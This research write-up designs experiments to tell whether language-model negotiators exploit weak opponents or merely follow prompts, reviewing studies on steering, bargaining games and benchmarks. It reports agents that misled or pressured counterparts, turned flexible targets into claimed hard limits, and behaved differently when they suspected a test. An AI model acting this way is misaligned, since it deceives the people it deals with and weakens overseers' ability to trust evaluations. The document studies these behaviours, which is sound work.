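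Steering also requires access to a model's internal activations. Outside researchers have this access for *open models*, which anyone can download. For closed models, such as current versions of Claude or GPT, the developers would have to run the experiments. Fan and colleagues repeated the probe experiment on Qwen-2-7B and found a similar pattern, but a direction's effect may still depend on how the model behaves without steering. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46% in the dictator game and Qwen 2.5-7B gave 15%, though with different prompts. Even open models of similar size may differ too much for one to predict how steering would affect another, and the latest closed models are much more capable than either of these.

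Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues varied the opponent's hardship. The recipient in the dictator prompts is just "another player", and the responder experiment changed only the size of the offer. The player who lost $100 in Sun and Zhang's compensation game comes closest to an opponent in trouble, but the model had caused the loss, and there was no matching game without the loss. These experiments can show that a change inside a model makes it more or less generous, but not that an opponent's hardship would cause that change.

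A method used with the dictator game could help connect the two. *Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025) extracted directions for details of the characters and situation, such as whether a player is male or female, and altered them while the model ran. A researcher could similarly extract a direction for an opponent who urgently needs money, add it while a model bargains under a neutral prompt, and see whether the model asks for more or less.

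## How to tell strategic choice from following the prompt

Without access to a model's internals, the best way to find out why it made a harsh offer is to vary one part of the prompt at a time and see how the offer changes. This works only if the possible explanations predict different offers, which they mostly do.

### Five explanations of one offer

Suppose a model selling for a client learns that the buyer has lost her only alternative, and it demands 70 of the 100 units of surplus. It may be following its instructions literally, taking "maximise profit" to mean "be tough" and demanding 70 from everyone. It may be playing a ruthless character because the prompt resembles the start of a story about someone exploiting a desperate buyer. It may have misread the payoffs and overlooked that the buyer can refuse. It may be repeating a pattern from its training text, where sellers open high.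 Or it may have inferred that a buyer with no alternative will accept less.

| Explanation | Demand after a hardship that leaves the payoffs alone | Demand after the opponent loses her fallback | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal obedience | Same | Same | Rises with the instruction, whoever the opponent is |
| Playing a character | Changes | Changes about as much | The tone of the story matters more than the numbers |
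| Misread payoffs | Erratic | Erratic | Changes when the same payoffs are easier to read |
| Familiar pattern | Same | Same | Persists when new payoffs make it a losing move |
| Strategic choice | Same | Rises | Rises with the size of the loss, and falls if the model loses its own fallback |

A model can follow its prompt and choose strategically at the same time. A model told to maximise profit does both if it presses a weak buyer harder than a strong one. The test should separate the harshness that the instruction produces by itself from the harshness that appears only when the opponent is also weak. Several explanations can each add a few points to the same demand, so the test should estimate how much each contributes instead of picking one.

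### Nine versions of one negotiation

In the Nash example from the background section, two sides divide 100 units, and each gets 20 if they don't reach a deal. A test can have the model and its opponent take turns making offers in that game, with a 5% chance after each refusal that the talks end and both get their fallbacks. This risk is necessary because without it, two very patient players who can walk away would settle on 50 each even if one of them had lost her fallback.

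Call the risk p, the surplus S, the model's fallback d1 and the opponent's d2. If both sides care only about money, each offers the other exactly what she could expect from refusing, as in Rubinstein's model. The model's best opening demand is then

(S + (1 − p)d1 − d2)/(2 − p)

With p = 0.05, the formula gives a demand of 50.8 when both fallbacks are 20 and 61.0 when the opponent's is 0. As p approaches zero, the demands approach the Nash solution, which is 50 and 60. A money-minded bargainer should therefore ask for about 10 points more when the opponent's fallback drops from 20 to 0.

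The experimenter then writes three descriptions of the opponent. In the first, she has no difficulty. In the second, her flat has flooded, but the insurer has paid for everything, she is in no hurry, and she would still get 20 without a deal. In the third, her only other customer has gone bankrupt and she would get nothing without a deal. The model making the offers reads the description and can respond to it.

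Each description is combined with each of three instructions, which makes nine versions. The first instruction contains only the rules and payoffs, the second adds the goal of getting the largest payoff possible, and the third includes a request to care how the opponent fares.

The opponent should be a program, because a second language model might plead or concede after reading about its own difficulties. This is why the urgency study could not separate the effect of a pushy buyer from that of a needy seller. In every version, the program refuses the first two offers with the same sentence, then uses the formula to decide which offers to accept.

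### The arithmetic, with invented numbers

The averages in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. They are opening demands out of 100.

| Instruction | No difficulty | Flooded flat | Lost fallback | Exploitation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only | 52 | 50 | 57 | +5 |
| Maximise | 60 | 60 | 71 | +11 |
| Sympathise | 50 | 44 | 42 | −8 |

The exploitation effect is the model's demand when its opponent has lost its fallback minus its demand when the opponent has no difficulty. When the prompt gives only the payoffs, the effect is half of the 10 points that the Nash solution predicts. With the instruction to maximise, it is about the full 10 points. The *interaction* is the difference between two such effects, and it measures how much an instruction changes the model's response to weakness. The instruction to maximise raises the effect by 6 points, and the instruction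 to sympathise lowers it by 13.

Running only the harshest version would give a demand of 71 but little evidence about its cause. The full table shows what contributes to the 19-point rise from 52 to 71. The instruction alone adds 8 points, since the model demands 60 even from a comfortable opponent. The lost fallback alone adds 5, and the remaining 6 appear only when the two are combined. If the model had been following the instruction literally, the middle row would read 60, 60, 60. A model playing a ruthless character might produce 60, 70, 70.

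Losing a fallback makes the opponent weaker but also more pitiable, so it can raise or lower the model's demand. In the top row, the flood lowers the demand by 2 points, so the opponent's weaker position after the bankruptcy may have raised it by 7 and pity may have lowered it by 2. This correction is rough because a bankrupt customer and a flooded flat may not arouse equal pity. A better check would state that the opponent gets 0 without a deal and mention no misfortune.

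Two more versions would help distinguish strategic choice from a learned habit of being tough on people in trouble. The Nash demand is 55 if the opponent's fallback is 10, and 40 if the model's client loses its fallback while the opponent keeps hers. The habit alone would not explain a lower demand when the model's own client is in trouble.

### Controls

Any story about the opponent makes the prompt longer and makes her seem more like a person. In dictator games with human players, revealing family names alone was enough to raise gifts. The test therefore needs a placebo story of the same length without hardship, such as one in which the opponent has repainted her shop. If the model's demand falls as much after this story as after one about a flood, hardship didn't cause the drop.

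Cosmetic changes to a prompt can also affect a model's choices. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Swapping the order of two actions in the prompt cut one model's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Such cosmetic changes made a significant difference in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in content, such as a selfish persona. However, an experimenter can't know in advance which cosmetic changes will matter.

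Reasoning seems to make models' choices depend less on the prompt. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two simultaneous choices match and the other wins if they differ. When models reasoned and the payoffs favoured one action, their choices differed across twelve versions of the prompt in only 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. I would still want to test about ten wordings of each version of the negotiation and see the effect in most of them.

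A comprehension check identifies models that don't respond to the opponent's weakness because they haven't understood it. The experimenter can ask what each side gets without a deal, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't prompt the model to think about it. *PieArena* is stricter and admits a model only if it walks away from a practice negotiation where no deal could suit both sides. Models that answer immediately need particular care. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Qwen3.8 playing without reasoning chose one action in 56% of replies when the opponent's prize was at one level and 52% when it was higher. A player who assumed that her opponent ignored his own prize, as people often do, would behave the same way, but it would be a mistake to call the model's behavior restraint.

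Opening offers also avoid the selection problem that affects final prices. In Eom and Khandwekar's urgency study, only two of the twelve scenarios produced a deal in every combination of language, urgency and buyer, so most of the price comparisons are between different goods. The study's data on opening offers and concessions come from every valid run.

Finally, the experimenter should treat the number of scenarios, not the number of runs, as the sample size. One bicycle in that study sold in 5 of 18 English negotiations and one electronic item sold in all 18, so a hundred more runs of the bicycle would mostly add information about that bicycle. Eom and Khandwekar therefore treat their 430 negotiations as twelve independent cases. If the nine versions were run in 30 scenarios, and the exploitation effect varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average effect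 would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points. An interaction is the difference between two effects, so its margin could be about 5.3 points, and the invented 6 points would be barely distinguishable from zero. Nine versions also allow 36 pairwise comparisons, so the experimenter should name the important ones before collecting any data.

### One-sided offers that are mistakes

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) shows how easily poor processing can be mistaken for ruthlessness. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group, and each was told to get the best payoff for its group. One copy chose a plan from a list of four, and all three voted on it. If any copy voted no, every group got its fallback.

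In one game the fallbacks were 41 points for the proposer's group and 42 for each of the others. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered a plan that paid its own group 77, the second group 33 and the third 71. The second representative voted no, since 33 was less than its group's fallback. Another plan would have paid every group more than its fallback, with 57 for the proposer's group. By asking for 77, the proposer left its group with 41, which was 16 points less than it would have received under that plan.

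Ali ran 60 such games with two copies of the proposer in each. Both saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. The copy with these counts reached an agreement that benefited everyone in 31 games, compared with 6 for the other copy. In 26 games only the copy with the counts reached one, and in one game only the copy without them did. Anyone could work out the counts from the payoff table, and they didn't change the goal, so at least some of the one-sided offers must have come from poor processing of the payoffs.

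Even with the counts, however, the proposer was still not a good strategist. Picking a plan at random would also have produced a mutually beneficial offer half the time. Of the 31 successful offers, 17 were the plan the other side had requested and only 14 were the compromise, which was worth more to the proposer. A proposer who understood the votes should have chosen the compromise every time. Ali points out that a model could match this result just by choosing any plan marked with a three.

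The same model had passed a screening test, finding its own best payoff in 11 of 12 cases and voting correctly in all 12 decisive ballots. It could read its own payoffs but often failed to combine other people's payoffs with their power to refuse. A comprehension check for the nine-version test should therefore include a question such as "Would she accept 15?" as well as questions about the numbers in the prompt.

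### Payoffs that contradict the familiar answer

To separate calculation from recall, an experimenter can change the payoffs so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with responders in the ultimatum game. He gave them 40 points for refusing, so accepting an offer of 33 was a mistake. He showed each model the same schedule of offers, from 10 to 50.

Only one of the twelve models began accepting offers at 40 points, the amount it would get by refusing. It was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and the only model trained to reason. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33, which is close to people's threshold in the ordinary game but too low in this one. Small models that answer without reasoning may therefore be misreading the prompt or following familiar patterns.

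They fit current frontier models less well. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol traded a machine part. The seller could spend $8,000 adapting it to one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wanted it. Without a contract, the buyer then made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller who has already spent the money will accept almost any price, which economists call the *hold-up problem*.

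Sellers without a contract never adapted the part, but sellers always did when the buyer had an option to buy at $15,000 and no right to make another offer. Because this is the textbook answer, the researchers also drew new numbers that make it wrong. In one set, the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted part, so adapting only added a cost, and none of the 48 sellers adapted. All the models answered the comprehension questions correctly, and the results were the same under two wordings.

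The researchers also deleted the sentence that told the agents to maximise profit, and no seller changed its investment. Buyers who were told that the seller had already paid for the adaptation still offered almost nothing. They can't have made these offers by literally obeying the deleted sentence, though one of the two wordings still described the payoffs as profit.

These buyers were as harsh as the game allows, but they did not exploit anyone in the sense used here. Under the profit instruction, they offered $0 or $1,000 whether or not the seller had paid for the adaptation, even in the half of the scenarios where its cost and the part's value were three times as large. The lost money is a payoff-irrelevant difficulty, because a seller who refuses gets nothing either way, and the buyers did not offer more out of sympathy. The game also could not have revealed exploitation at offers of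 $0, because those offers could not go lower. The nine-version test needs a game in which the usual demand is somewhere in the middle of the possible range.

### When the user joins in

An agent can also bargain differently when the person it works for is involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations with and without a user in 11,200 runs covering seven games and eight models. The game, the goal and the user's preferences were the same in both conditions. Without a user, the agent's prompt contained those preferences. With a user, the agent had to ask for them, could consult the user during the talks, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user, and the opposing agent never had a user.

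Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 36% in a simple sale and 26% in an ultimatum game, but close to zero in two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be chance. Agents with a user opened 0.3 standard deviations more aggressively on average and conceded in smaller steps. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs, compared with 2.9% for agents without a user. For example, one user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

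Two further conditions suggest that the agents earned more because of what users told them. The gain disappeared when the user replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user spoke freely before the talks and then became passive. If so, a user's messages are additional instructions that the agent receives in stages.

Pan and colleagues found that the share of agents that misled or improperly pressured the other side rose from 2.6% without a user to 5.5% with one, and was still around 4% in the two conditions with a mostly passive user. Longer conversations explained only about a third of the increase. This misconduct was almost uncorrelated with payouts, so it doesn't look like a tactic that worked.

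None of the opponents was in difficulty, and their position was the same in both conditions, so the agents became harsher because of something on their own side. If users took part in only some versions of the nine-version test, an experimenter would mistake this effect for exploitation. An experimenter should keep the user's role the same in every version, then repeat the whole test with a user present, because a model may look milder when tested alone than when a client uses it.

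### Reasoning traces and awareness of being tested

Many models write out their reasoning before an offer, but the stated reason could be a plausible story about an offer that had other causes, so it needs to be checked against behaviour. In one hold-up game the seller wrote, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt," which is what game theory recommends. This would be good evidence of calculation even if the seller had composed the reason after deciding, but only because its behaviour in the experiment with new numbers matched that reasoning.

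Reasoning traces are most useful for finding mistakes. If the prompt puts the opponent's fallback at 0 but the trace gives it as 20, that mistake explains an unchanged demand better than restraint does. Traces can also support a strategic reading if readers who don't know which version of the prompt produced each trace find mentions of the lost fallback, and the model demands more in those runs.

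But asking for reasoning can change the behaviour under study. One of Bin Tareaf's models cooperated 99 percentage points less when prompted to think step by step. Yao and colleagues noticed a subtler problem in their first experiment, where sellers had to state the revenue they expected with and without adapting. That is almost the same as telling them to compare profits, so the researchers dropped the question before testing what happened without the profit instruction.

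A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values bias their answers, found that adding a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. The note also made almost all the models mention being tested more often. A model's failure to mention a test is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned a test, but it treats its count as a lower bound. *Value Leakage* also warns that the summaries companies publish in place of raw reasoning may omit such remarks. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose.

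In the nine-version test, this suspicion would not cancel out when the versions are compared. A negotiation that mentions a flooded flat looks much more like a test of kindness than one that doesn't, so a model might soften its demands only in the versions with a hardship, making the measured exploitation effect too small. Placing the negotiation within a longer stretch of routine work should help. The experimenter could also add an explicit note about testing to half the runs of every version. If the exploitation effect is smaller with the note, the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. The runs without the note then give a better estimate of the effect in deployment, though that estimate may still be too low.

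### What TERMS-Bench measures

TERMS-Bench, from *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), already has a scripted opponent for price negotiations. The opponent is a program with a secret price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A language model only puts the program's decisions into words. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, some of which had no possible deal.

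The benchmark reports six measures. Three cover negotiations where a deal is possible: how often the model gets one, its share of the surplus in the deals it makes, and its share when failed negotiations count as zero. The other three are how often it agrees when no deal makes sense, how wrong its stated beliefs about the opponent are, and how often it breaks a serious rule, for example by crossing its own limit. The table gives some of the results and those of a simple program that gives up 30% of its remaining margin with each offer.

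| Agent | Possible deals made | Share of surplus, failures as zero | Error in beliefs about the opponent | Negotiations with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 | 1.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 39% | none stated | 0% |

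The newer models reach deals at nearly the same rate, but their shares differ considerably. Grok had the most accurate beliefs of the thirteen models but only a middling share, so here too, understanding an opponent and profiting from that understanding are separate skills.

Zhang and colleagues also gave models extra information and measured how much it closed the gap between their results and those of a near-optimal strategy. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 how likely each type of opponent was, given the offers so far, closed 1% of the gap. Telling it the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance closed all of it. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either. The Opus 4.7 result qualifies the grocery experiment, where the model did worse when only it knew the other side's limit. A strong model apparently can profit from a disclosed weakness under some conditions, which in TERMS-Bench included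 reasoning at length and bargaining against a program. It is unclear which of the three facts Opus 4.7 used.

Some of the negotiations make the opponent more urgent than usual. Higher earnings in these negotiations don't by themselves show exploitation, because an urgent opponent concedes faster and accepts sooner, and a model could benefit without detecting the urgency. The simple programs provide a baseline. They follow the same concession rule against everyone, so their extra earnings against urgent opponents come entirely from the opponent's haste. Only a model's gain beyond that baseline could come from adapting to the urgency.

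### Does everything follow from the prompt anyway?

Someone might object that there is no real distinction between strategic choice and following the prompt. A model's output depends on its training, its prompt and some randomness, and the buyer's weakness is part of the prompt. So a model that presses only weak buyers is following its prompt just as much as one that presses every buyer.

The objection is correct, but the two models still differ. They give the same answer to one prompt and different answers to others, and the nine-version test measures this difference. The objection does mean that no experiment can reveal how a model bargains without a prompt. Liang and Xu therefore describe the shares in their supply-chain study as behaviour under a common set of prompts, not as an intrinsic bias.

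Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention roughly as follows. An agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have reason to act as it does once the outcome was guaranteed anyway. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. The test showed which outcome the hints were meant to produce, even though the goal came entirely from the prompt.

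The same idea can be applied to a harsh seller by telling it that a third party will top up its client's revenue to a fixed amount, whatever the buyer pays. A seller that was harsh to get more money from the buyer then has no reason to be, while one that was playing a tough character or repeating a haggling routine should stay harsh.

Such tests can mislead when the added sentence does more than guarantee the outcome. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what the text was about, or led it to put avoiding harm above being helpful. A sentence about a buyer's distress could affect a seller in the same way, which is another reason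 to include a version that says the buyer has lost the fallback but leaves out the misfortune.

If a model presses weak opponents only when prompted to maximise profit, a developer can stop it by rewriting one line of the prompt. But removing that line won't be enough if the model does so with the payoffs alone, just as removing it made no difference to the buyers in the hold-up game.
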